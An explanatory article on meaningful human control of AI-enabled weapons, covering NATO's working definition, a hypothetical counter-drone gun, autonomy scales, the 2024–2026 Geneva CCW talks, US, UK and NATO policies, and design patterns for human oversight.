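# Meaningful human control of AI-enabled weapons and what people need in order to intervene

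## What human control of a weapon means

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep a real say over the use of force when weapons or targeting software rely on artificial intelligence (AI). NATO researchers use a working description in which people have this control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system in order to bring about or prevent an effect. The phrase began in campaigning on autonomous weapons and has since spread to diplomacy, law, military research and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most people in those fields accept that a human should be in control, but they agree far less on what that human must know and be able to do.

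A hypothetical gun protects an air base from small attack drones. Its radar and cameras detect objects flying towards the base, software classifies each one as hostile, friendly or unknown, and the gun aims and fires at the hostile ones. An operator sits in a cabin with a screen and a stop button. A friendly reconnaissance drone returns with a broken identification transmitter, and the software classifies it as hostile. The screen shows it with the same red symbol it uses for every hostile object, and the gun fires before the operator can find out whose drone it is.

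The operator was awake and formally in charge, and the button worked. But given what the screen showed and how little time there was, the operator could have saved the drone only by a lucky guess or by stopping the gun from firing at anything, including attackers. Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that diplomats at the UN weapons talks now call this "nominal" human control. A person is there, mostly to satisfy a policy, but lacks the time, understanding or means to change what the system does. That person may also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Friendly fire of this kind has happened, most famously in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

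Asking the operator for consent before every shot would not necessarily give the operator control of the weapon. An operator who sees only a red symbol will press "fire" because the symbol is red. The British non-profit organisation Article 36 (2016) started from two premises. One was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the weapon. The other was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.

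### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than today's AI. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, pointed to anti-missile systems on ships, which already fired when their sensors registered certain indicators of a target.

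Adding one function can also move a weapon into this class. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* describes armed drones that enemy jamming used to defeat, because most of them needed an operator to keep them on course. AI now lets some of them track a target and correct their own course in the last stretch of the flight, and the agency concludes that this turns a remote-controlled system into one with full or nearly full autonomy. That conclusion is debatable if the operator picked the target before the signal failed, because the drone is then only completing an attack that a person chose. But if the drone can pick a new target on the way, it may attack one that no person chose.

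A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, and a person decides what to do with them. The gun's classifier would become one if the base removed the gun and sent the red symbols to an officer who commands other weapons. Such software is in use on a large scale. NATO (2026) announced that its Maven Smart System, which the alliance bought to merge intelligence and support targeting and planning, had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. With decision support, a person has to accept a classification error before it does harm, which is a safeguard only if that person is in a position to notice the error. NATO's working description uses the general term "AI-based systems", so it covers both kinds.

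Some researchers dislike the word "autonomous". Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that systems have autonomy only within bounds, just as people are rational only within bounds in Herbert Simon's account, and that this is why meaningful human control is possible. This view is useful to someone who has to specify a weapon because it directs attention to who sets the bounds, how tight they are, and who can move them while the weapon is operating.

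### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

The gun's designers can place the human decision at different points. Under approval control, the gun fires only if the operator consents. Under veto control, it fires unless the operator stops it in time. With advance limits, a commander decides before activation what kinds of object the gun may engage, in which sector, for how long and with what behaviour, and the gun then operates within those limits. The three can be combined, for example by using veto control within tight advance limits.

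Many writers call approval control "in the loop" and veto control "on the loop", but these terms mislead because "on the loop" is used in different ways. Boardman and McNeish use it for an operator who watches the system and can intervene in real time. The US National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses it for operations so fast or so full of data that nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs, though the person may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. An operator with a stop button might therefore save the friendly drone under Boardman and McNeish's definition, but could only protect later drones under the academies' definition.

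Real-time control is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish list the usual causes: an enemy or the weather cuts communications, a close-in defence weapon has to respond too fast, one person has too many systems to supervise, or there is more information than anyone can take in. Limits set beforehand may then be the only feasible form of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) examines a formal version, the "advance control directive", a prior contract through which humans authorise particular actions for a future context. It is intended for operations that run very slowly or faster than people can follow. Its writers must think through the moral and legal contingencies early, because nobody will be there to judge them when they arise.

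People disagree about how much control limits set in advance provide. Article 36 noted in 2013 that supporters of existing anti-missile guns defend them on the ground that the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and how long the guns run. But the organisation also observed that some human will set parameters for even the most autonomous weapon imaginable, and that this alone "is clearly not sufficient human control". According to its 2016 paper, letting a weapon operate independently over a larger area or for longer in a given environment reduces control, because the outcome is harder to foresee. Unexpected people may enter the area, or the commander's intentions may change. The environment also matters, since a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a small piece of land.

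Engineers have long described the division of work between people and machines with a ten-step scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. Boardman and Butcher (2019), who reported the first NATO work on human control of AI, reproduce the scale. The table paraphrases its steps and applies them to the gun.

| Step | What the computer does | The gun at this step |
|---|---|---|
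| 1 | Gives no help | The operator spots the drone, aims and fires by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen shows every object within range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only the most threatening objects |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends one target; the operator aims and fires |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The gun aims and waits for consent |
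| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The gun aims and fires unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The gun fires and reports each shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The gun fires; the operator has to open the log to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event | The gun reports only shots that its software flags |
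| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The gun fires, with no report and no working stop button |

Decision support covers steps two to four, approval control is step five, and veto control is step six. From step six upwards, the gun can attack without further human action. Advance limits have no step of their own. Suppose one gun may fire only at small, low objects over the water during one raid, while another may fire in any direction all month. They can both be at step seven, although the commander of the first has far more control.

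Boardman and Butcher find the scale too simple. A step number shows who acts, but not whether that person has the knowledge or time to act well. The operator who consents to red symbols is at step five, well on the human side of the scale, but controls very little. The number is also fixed, whereas they hold that control has to change with the operational environment, the command structure and systems that adapt. There also isn't always one person to place on the scale. Van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, treats control as spread over time and over several people, some of whom act long before the weapon fires. For the gun, these people would include the engineer who set the classifier's threshold, the commander who drew the firing sector and the operator in the cabin.

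### From campaign phrase to working description

The organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and used it in 2013 to press the British government, which had promised that weapons would always remain under human control but had not said what that meant. Article 36 asked for adequate information for the people who plan and carry out an attack, a positive human action to start it, and accountability for the result. In November of that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked the states that negotiate under that UN treaty at what point human control stops being meaningful.

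According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the idea had become a central theme of the talks by 2014. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute its success partly to "constructive ambiguity": delegates could discuss it without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. But UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what a human was supposed to control. Someone who can switch the gun on and off has control over a weapon system, but control over individual attacks requires human judgement about each one. A single attack may include several shots at several objects. Liu and Xu find that there is still no universally accepted definition, and governments' current rules use a variety of other terms.

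NATO began studying the subject through an exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, in its human factors and medicine research programme. Boardman and Butcher's 2019 paper came out of that team and contained the working description. A larger group, HFM-330, adopted that description as the common basis for four years of research, and NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

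Under this description, people must be able to "influence" the system. This is a weaker requirement than directing its every movement, and limits set in advance can meet it. People's choices must be informed and timely, but the effect they can prevent may be immediate or in the future. A commander who sees the gun misclassify drones on Monday and narrows its sector for Tuesday is therefore exercising control.

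### The six dimensions

The exploratory team divided control into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish restate. Each is a matter of degree, and any one can fail even when the others are met.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which the person can choose among all available courses of action. The gun's operator lacks it if the panel offers only "engage" and "hold" when the base could also jam the drone or radio the neighbouring unit. A standing order never to hold fire would also remove the choice, even with no fault in the equipment.

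The person must also be able to change the system's behaviour, in real time or through bounds set beforehand. Suppose the operator recognises the friendly drone and wants to spare it, but two attackers are close behind. If the button stops the whole gun, the operator cannot spare the drone without also ceasing fire on the attackers.

An operator needs enough time to take in the information, decide, and affect the system. The operator in the opening case most obviously lacked time, because he or she could have phoned the neighbouring unit but would have learned the truth only after the shot. The discussion of the choice between approval and veto covers how many seconds are available and how to count them.

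An operator understands the situation when they know what is happening accurately enough to make an informed choice. If nobody has told the operator that a friendly unit is flying drones that night, they have no reason to doubt a red symbol marking a drone as hostile, even on a good screen.

Understanding the system means knowing where its information comes from, how good that information is, and why it recommends or does what it does. One red symbol on the operator's display may be based on a single faint radar return, and another on radar, camera and radio signals together. If the two look the same, the operator cannot tell which one needs checking.

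The last dimension is the ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances and how the environment will affect it. A commander who does not know how the gun behaves when a friendly drone and a hostile one fly close together cannot set sensible limits for an evening when both will be in the air. Article 36 argues that predictability depends only partly on the technology itself and mainly on how the technology interacts with the place where it is used, so a gun that behaved predictably in desert trials may not do so beside a harbour full of gulls.

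More of one dimension does not make up for the absence of another. Having ten minutes to decide does not help an operator who has no information. The list describes what a person is able to do and omits accountability, which Article 36 included in both 2013 and 2016. It also sets no thresholds. When HFM-330 turned the six dimensions into sample requirements for buyers of military systems, it left amounts such as "sufficient time" in square brackets for each project to fill in. That is reasonable, given how much weapons differ, but it allows a supplier to cite all six dimensions and still deliver only nominal control.

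### What the person sees and what the person knows

Three terms from human-factors research help distinguish the dimension of understanding from that of prediction. The first is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. At the gun, an operator with all three would perceive an object coming in low from the north, comprehend that it is the base's own drone returning, and project that it will soon enter the firing sector. The operator in the opening case never got past the first level. Endsley found 47 studies, some of them of military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. The link therefore appears in many kinds of work, but the number of studies doesn't show how strong it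 is in any of them.

The academies add that people who oversee an AI system need situation awareness of the system as well as of the world: the system's status, what information it has, how well it is performing and how well it is about to perform. This closely matches NATO's dimension of system understanding.

Display transparency is how well a display shows an operator what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A transparent display for the gun would show which object the barrel is turning towards, the evidence behind that object's classification, and when the gun will fire. Article 36 uses "transparent" differently, to describe technology whose practical users can understand how it works. A gun with a simple, well-understood mechanism could have a screen that doesn't show what the gun is currently doing, and the reverse is also possible.

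A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails. Situation awareness changes from second to second, while the mental model stays fairly stable, and the person uses it to interpret the symbols. An operator who knows that the classifier confuses returning drones with attackers when their transmitters fail will question whether a lone red symbol from the north is really an attacker. Training and experience build this knowledge, and Boardman and McNeish point out that the interface does too. The knowledge can go out of date, for example when an update changes the classifier overnight. The academies describe a related problem in systems that shift tasks between person and machine during use. The operator has to keep track of who is doing what, which used to be stable background knowledge.

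### Two reasons for wanting control

The NATO team distinguished two purposes of human control. Meaningful human control, in the narrower sense used for this distinction, serves legal and ethical obligations, while effective human control serves system performance and military success. NATO's working description covers both purposes, which often call for the same equipment. For example, a screen that prevents operators from shooting down their own side's drone serves both.

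Effective control of a weapon can conflict with human judgement of each target, as when a gun defends a base against a heavy drone raid. If the gun needs approval for every shot, a person judges each target, but the operator may fall behind and let through a drone that kills people on the base. If the gun fires freely in a wide sector all night, it may stop more drones, but one human judgement made in the evening has to cover everything that flies there until morning. Effective control can also be used unlawfully, since a well-informed commander whose weapon responds quickly and reliably can use it to attack something that the law protects.

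The sharper disagreement is about what happens as the machines improve. The military case for a human in the process weakens if the classifier becomes better than any operator at telling drones apart, because that case depends on what the human contributes. Article 36's legal argument does not depend on performance. The laws of war place duties on people, requiring those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target and to be able to cancel or suspend the attack. In the organisation's view, a machine that imitates these judgements, however accurately, is not applying the law. Article 36 particularly fears that autonomy will lead to "an attack" being defined so broadly that a single approval covers a whole operation.

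The British Ministry of Defence took the opposite view in a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length. The note concluded that an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data "would be entirely legal" if one could show that the controlling system properly assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. The ministry has since said it opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but the legal question remains. By the ministry's 2011 reasoning, a good enough machine would remove much of the legal case for control along with the military one, whereas Article 36's position is that the legal case stands however good the machine becomes.

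## What treaty talks, governments and NATO require

No treaty yet sets out how much control people must have over an autonomous weapon. The closest is a list of elements that diplomats agreed in Geneva in September 2026. Armed forces also follow their own rules, including an American directive, a British policy and the AI principles that NATO members adopted. All of these texts leave open how much control is required, so anyone who buys or tests a weapon has to translate their wording into criteria that an observer can check.

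### Where the Geneva talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue.

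Many states wanted that conference to open negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 of them in September, including a majority of the CCW's members (*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the experts had left open.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and gave the experts two more years. They will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding, according to Anews. By the time of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that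 the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported.

Russia and the United States opposed a commitment to binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*, describes Russia as dragging out the talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent. In September, Russia's delegate had welcomed the experts' report and accepted that human control helps to ensure lawful use. But he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, which would let each government decide alone whether it had met the standard.

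The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that go further than the elements. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day is a military objective only because of its use, and it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. The restriction could be awkward to apply to the counter-drone gun. A base needs protection both from purpose-built attack drones, which are military by nature, and from ordinary camera drones with grenades taped to them, which are arguably military objectives only by use.

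### The elements on human judgement and control

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains a full set of control provisions, which the delegations then disputed until September. It covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

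Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how states should interpret the final version of this definition. According to the United Nations transcript, which is automatic and unofficial like the others from these meetings, he said that whether the definition covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. The definition would then cover a gun with an automatic mode even if the manufacturer built it mainly to fire with an operator's consent. He also distinguished a particular formation that personnel have chosen from a class of targets from which the system chooses. The same distinction applies between a jammed drone that finishes attacking the target people chose and one that picks another.

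The central provision of the December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Judgement means a person's assessment of matters such as whether an object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Control makes the weapon follow that assessment. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of both depend on the circumstances. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked states whether the term allows for people to sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

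The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. The first is that the weapon operates within a responsible chain of command and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. At the air base, evidence of this would be a record, made before activation, in which a named officer explains why the gun may lawfully fire at this class of object in this sector. A signature alone would be weak evidence, so an interviewer could ask the officer what the classifier reacts to and which friendly units are flying that night.

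Next, the people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. This is the easiest measure to test. If a commander allows the gun ten engagements, for example, testers can present eleven targets and see whether it holds its fire until someone renews the authority. Anticipation is harder to check, but testers could have the commander predict what the gun will do in a series of trials and compare the predictions with the results.

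Another measure bars the system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. A gun that gradually began treating larger aircraft as targets would break this rule. But "significantly" is undefined, so a small shift in the classifier's threshold might or might not count. Israel proposed in September to prohibit only changes that would violate the laws of war, since lawful updates may take place within preset limits. Testers would find Israel's version much harder to apply, because they can look up who authorised an update but may not be able to tell whether it was lawful until after an attack.

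Under the draft, the weapon can be one that people are able to deactivate "in a timely manner", "and/or" one that destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A gun that shuts down automatically but has no stop button could therefore pass. The draft also doesn't specify when deactivation must happen to count as "timely". To protect the friendly drone, it would have to happen before the gun fires, but a supplier might prefer "timely" to mean before the next engagement.

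The last measure confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Elsewhere the draft recommends understandable interfaces, training in the system's capabilities and limits, realistic testing, and steps against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Mexico, in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), asked for tests that reflect how unpredictable real combat is. For an interface to count as "understandable", trained operators should at a minimum be able to look at a red symbol and correctly explain why it is red. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), called this kind of functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control.

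### What changed before adoption

The final report is weaker than the drafts in several places. Human Rights Watch found that it no longer refers to ethical considerations or to design and development. Omitting design and development matters for control because nobody can add a better display or a selective stop function at the time of an attack. The final report also omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, although the ICRC had described predictability and reliability as essential to making human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

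The chair told the preparatory meeting that the elements still require that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. When he presented a revised draft to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) on 3 September, he had explained the phrase "can be understood" by saying that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. His reason is practical, but the wording lowers the standard of proof. A supplier could use a good manual to show that people can understand the weapon, but showing that they do understand it requires testing the operators.

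States also reversed "human judgement and control" into "control and human judgement". Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might come to mean that a machine controls itself. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked states to attach "human" to both words. Britain supported the reversal because human mechanisms are only one part of how armed forces control their weapons. That is true, since a mechanical stop on a gun turret limits where the gun can fire even when nobody is watching. It also means that a military could list many technical and organisational controls for a gun whose operator cannot stop it.

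### The American directive, British policy and NATO's principles

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

The January 2023 text is more specific about equipment than the Geneva elements. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and it must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Training and doctrine must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the operators' and commanders' intentions,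 or else break off or seek further input from the operator. A tester could check this last requirement by moving a target out of the gun's permitted sector during an engagement.

Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including those that defend a crewed installation against sudden or massed attacks by drones and missiles. The counter-drone gun would probably fall under this exemption, so the Pentagon's leadership would not have to examine whether its operators have enough time to judge a target. The rules on interfaces, training and testing would still apply.

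*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a British Ministry of Defence policy statement of June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is a looser word than "control", since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it. The ministry rejects a general demand for real-time supervision, giving the example of a ship that has to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a human can react. The statement also sets out more specific principles. Defence organisations must define how people exercise control throughout a system's life, and the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. An auditor checking a gun, for example, could ask to see the document that defines the means of control and then ask the operator to use each of them.

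NATO members adopted six principles of responsible use in the alliance's October 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover decision-support software that recommends targets to a commander, which the Geneva elements leave out. Governability, the principle closest to human control, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

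Buyers can easily overlook detection. The operator in the opening case had a working stop button but no sign that anything was wrong. Whether the gun showed "unintended behaviour" is also open to argument. It did what its makers intended by firing at an object it had classified as hostile, so it would pass a test that covered only malfunctions. A useful test of governability therefore has to include plausible misclassifications as well as broken hardware.

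The table compares these standards. The fourth column lists suggested evidence for the gun; the texts do not prescribe it.

| Text | Phrase | What operators should have | Evidence that would show it | What stays undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December 2025 draft); "control and human judgement" (September 2026) | Limits on the weapon's operation, a way to deactivate it or an automatic shutdown, training and an understandable interface (December draft) | The gun stays within every limit in trials; commanders predict its behaviour correctly; a stop takes effect before the next shot | How much control each context requires; what "timely" means; whether the measures are duties |
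| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | A readable interface, feedback on status, clear steps to activate and deactivate, realistic training | Trained operators report the gun's status correctly and shut it down under realistic pressure; the gun breaks off outside its limits | What level is appropriate, and who may find it too low |
| UK policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Defined means of control and an appropriate understanding of the system | A document names each means of control and its user; those users can operate it and explain the gun's outputs | Whether involvement includes the power to change the outcome |
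| NATO governability | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" | Ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | Operators notice misclassifications that testers have planted, and stop the gun before it fires | Whether an error within the intended function counts; how fast detection must be |

### Is the phrase too vague for law?

The Geneva elements do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The meeting list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Critics have long argued that the word "meaningful" cannot support a legal rule, because a commander could not use it to determine before an attack whether the attack would be lawful. Two governments could both promise meaningful control while one required approval for every shot and the other required only a single order in the evening.

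The critics' own terms are no more precise than "meaningful". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States defended "appropriate" as a flexible word, arguing that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The disagreement is therefore also about whether human control is a legal duty in its own right. The early September debate, recorded in another United Nations transcript, was largely about this question.

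Israel held that existing law is sufficient and that judgement and control are possible means of complying with it, not a separate rule. Türkiye put a similar understanding on record before the adoption. The ICRC also denied that it was asking for something new, but it went further than Israel. Existing law already obliges people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in a specific attack, so in the ICRC's view they need control over those effects, though not necessarily direct control over the machine. The drafting history gives the critics some grounds for suspicion, because the chair had moved the concept out of the part on existing law and into the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

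Supporters answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that requirements have to vary with context. Norway argued that the quality, extent and form of control depend on the situation, and the ICRC noted that the draft measures deliberately set no maximum area or duration. A fixed number could easily do harm. A treaty that required ten seconds for every decision would outlaw defensive guns that have to fire sooner and permit a gun whose operator stares at an uninformative screen for ten seconds.

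Singapore objected to a proposal that would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It read this as constant human control, which it considered impossible when an air-defence weapon has only seconds to respond. Norway replied that the proposal only required people to be able to apply the outcome of a judgement to the weapon at the time the law requires that judgement. If a neighbouring unit begins to fly drones at midnight, for example, the commander has to reconsider the limits set that evening and be able to change them. Norway's reading is workable for the gun between raids, but it offers little during a raid that lasts seconds, when the limits already in force have to be adequate.

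Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander may study the forecast and flight plans carefully and decide in good faith that the gun will behave lawfully, yet have no means of restraining it when it does not. Pakistan feared that the chair's wording at that stage would let such a decision replace control. Nigeria likewise wanted the text to rule out nominal human involvement. Testers could use Pakistan's distinction because engineers can measure capacity before anyone uses the weapon, whereas an investigator can judge care only from what the commander knew and did.

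States never agreed on whether the listed measures are obligations. Canada and Israel treated them as options that depend on the circumstances. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, with details that vary from case to case, and Bangladesh warned that permissive wording would make safeguards optional. The ICRC's position is stronger, at least for limits on target types, area and duration. Circumstances can justify a limit of two hours at one base and twenty minutes at another, but it is hard to think of an autonomous weapon that should have no time limit at all. A rule could require each weapons programme to set its own limits and justify them in writing before trials begin. Testers could then fail a weapon that exceeded its limits, and lawyers could challenge limits that were too generous.

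## Choosing the form of control and checking that there is time for it

A project that builds the counter-drone gun has to turn wording such as "context-appropriate" into a specific form of control for every decision that leads to a shot. Designers can start by listing the decisions that may cause irreversible harm and choosing approval control, veto control or advance limits for each one. They then check whether the people involved have enough time to do what that form of control requires. Choices that look sensible often fail this check, and the designers then have to change the form of control, the equipment or the gun's position.

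### Listing the decisions that nobody can undo

The gun can turn its barrel towards an object without human approval, because turning does no harm in itself. Firing needs human control because a shot cannot be called back. Earlier decisions need it too, such as when a commander switches the gun to automatic mode and draws its sector, or an engineer loads an update that changes which shapes the classifier treats as hostile. Any of these acts can lead to a wrong shot hours later without a further human decision. Holding fire also needs human control, since an attacker that gets through may kill people on the base.

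Firing may need a different form of control for each kind of object. The table gives one possible allocation, which, like the gun, is hypothetical.

| Decision | Form of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at an object large enough to carry people | Approval by the operator | If nobody answers, the gun must not fire |
| Fire at a small, slow object classified as hostile | Veto by the operator | Most such objects are attackers, and a wrong shot costs a machine |
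| Fire at a very fast object heading for the base | Advance limits set by the commander | No operator can respond in time |
| Widen the sector or extend the hours of automatic fire | Approval by the commander | The change affects many later shots, and nobody has to make it in seconds |
| Load a new version of the classifier | Approval by the commander after trials | An error would affect every later classification |

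Approval and veto differ most when the operator does not answer, perhaps because the link has failed or the operator is still unsure. Suppose that over a season operators fail to answer in time for 100 small objects, of which 95 are attackers and five are friendly drones. Under veto control, the base's side would lose up to five drones, while under approval control 95 attackers would continue towards the base. A commander could reasonably choose the veto. The choice would be different if one of the 100 objects might be an air ambulance, because a commander with a legal duty to verify targets cannot treat its passengers' deaths as an acceptable error.

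### When, by whom and how directly

The NATO HFM-330 group's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* classifies control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, alone or as a distributed group, and directly or indirectly. An operator who forbids a particular shot exercises direct control in real time. A commander who tells the gun to protect the fuel store but lets it pick the targets exercises indirect control beforehand.

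The terms approval, veto and advance limits describe only when a person exercises control, so a specification that includes a veto must also name who holds it. The operator in the cabin can react fastest, but an officer in the air-defence centre may be the one who knows which friendly units are flying. If the officer has that knowledge and the operator has the button, the design must allow time for them to talk to each other.

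Some of the most useful control doesn't depend on a stop button. Boardman and McNeish point out that commanders can limit a system's effects by deciding where, when and how to use it, based on what they know about who else is in the area and how fast the situation is changing. At the air base, the commander could order friendly drones to stay out of the gun's sector during the hours when it fires automatically. That order would have protected the reconnaissance drone in the opening case more reliably than a better stop button. It would also have reduced the neighbouring unit's flying time, so somebody with authority over both units has to give it.

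### Five patterns of control

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns of control that place different mental demands on people. They hold that control is meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity left to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough in its surroundings.

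The simplest pattern is real-time control, in which the machine responds at once to a person's instruction. It includes both steering by remote control and supervision by someone who steps in when necessary, so it covers approval and veto. One example is a soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone. Researchers understand this pattern well, and the person can react to unforeseen events. It requires a reliable link and a pace that people can follow. The person must also be aware of moral and legal matters. The soldier has to realise, for instance, that the camera is pointed into a family's courtyard.

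Several people can share real-time control when the work is too much for one. A Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft that carries missiles, has a pilot and a sensor operator, and often a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them needs all the information, but together they must have it all and pass it on in time. When the gun shot down the friendly drone, the neighbouring unit knew whose drone it was and the operator could have stopped the gun, but they were not working as one team.

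In prior control, people give precise instructions that the machine carries out perhaps hours or days later. It suits the cases already described in which nobody can control a system in real time, and also missions on which radio signals would reveal the machine's position. People have to imagine future situations, which van Diggelen and colleagues call "anticipatory awareness", and look further ahead than the projection in Endsley's account of situation awareness. Their example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles for up to two hours in search of a radar with a specified signal and then attacks it without further human action. The user therefore has to foresee only two hours, and the makers did not design the Harpy for unpredictable places such as cities.

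The Harpy illustrates a sensible limit better than it illustrates complete control. The signal it detects can identify a radar but not the people nearby. If the radar is on a truck that parks beside a clinic after the Harpy's launch, a user who expected an isolated radar no longer has an accurate picture of the target's surroundings, even though the two hours have not run out.

With goal-based control, people set a goal and the machine works out the actions. This saves the operator from writing a plan for every contingency, and it suits places where a fixed plan would soon be out of date. However, the operator must understand how the system turns goals into behaviour. This need not mean knowing its mathematics, since a driver can use a navigation device without being able to program one. In *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film, tiny drones hunt people whose photographs someone has uploaded.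 An operator could hardly predict how the drones would treat a lookalike, a half-hidden face or a target in a crowd, so van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that the control is insufficient. They also argue that trusting the manufacturer and the certifying agency does not solve this, because the people at both are too far from the event, and know too little about it, to have made the moral decision.

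The most ambitious pattern van Diggelen and colleagues describe is human-machine teaming. For example, two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots search a house, and the robots scout ahead and report what they find. People and machines coordinate when they need to and work without contact when they can. This reduces people's workload compared with constantly supervising the machines, but keeps them ready to act. When they wrote, van Diggelen and colleagues judged that AI could not yet work in a team well enough for this. Even with more capable software, the soldiers would need time to build justified trust in the robots through experience with them.

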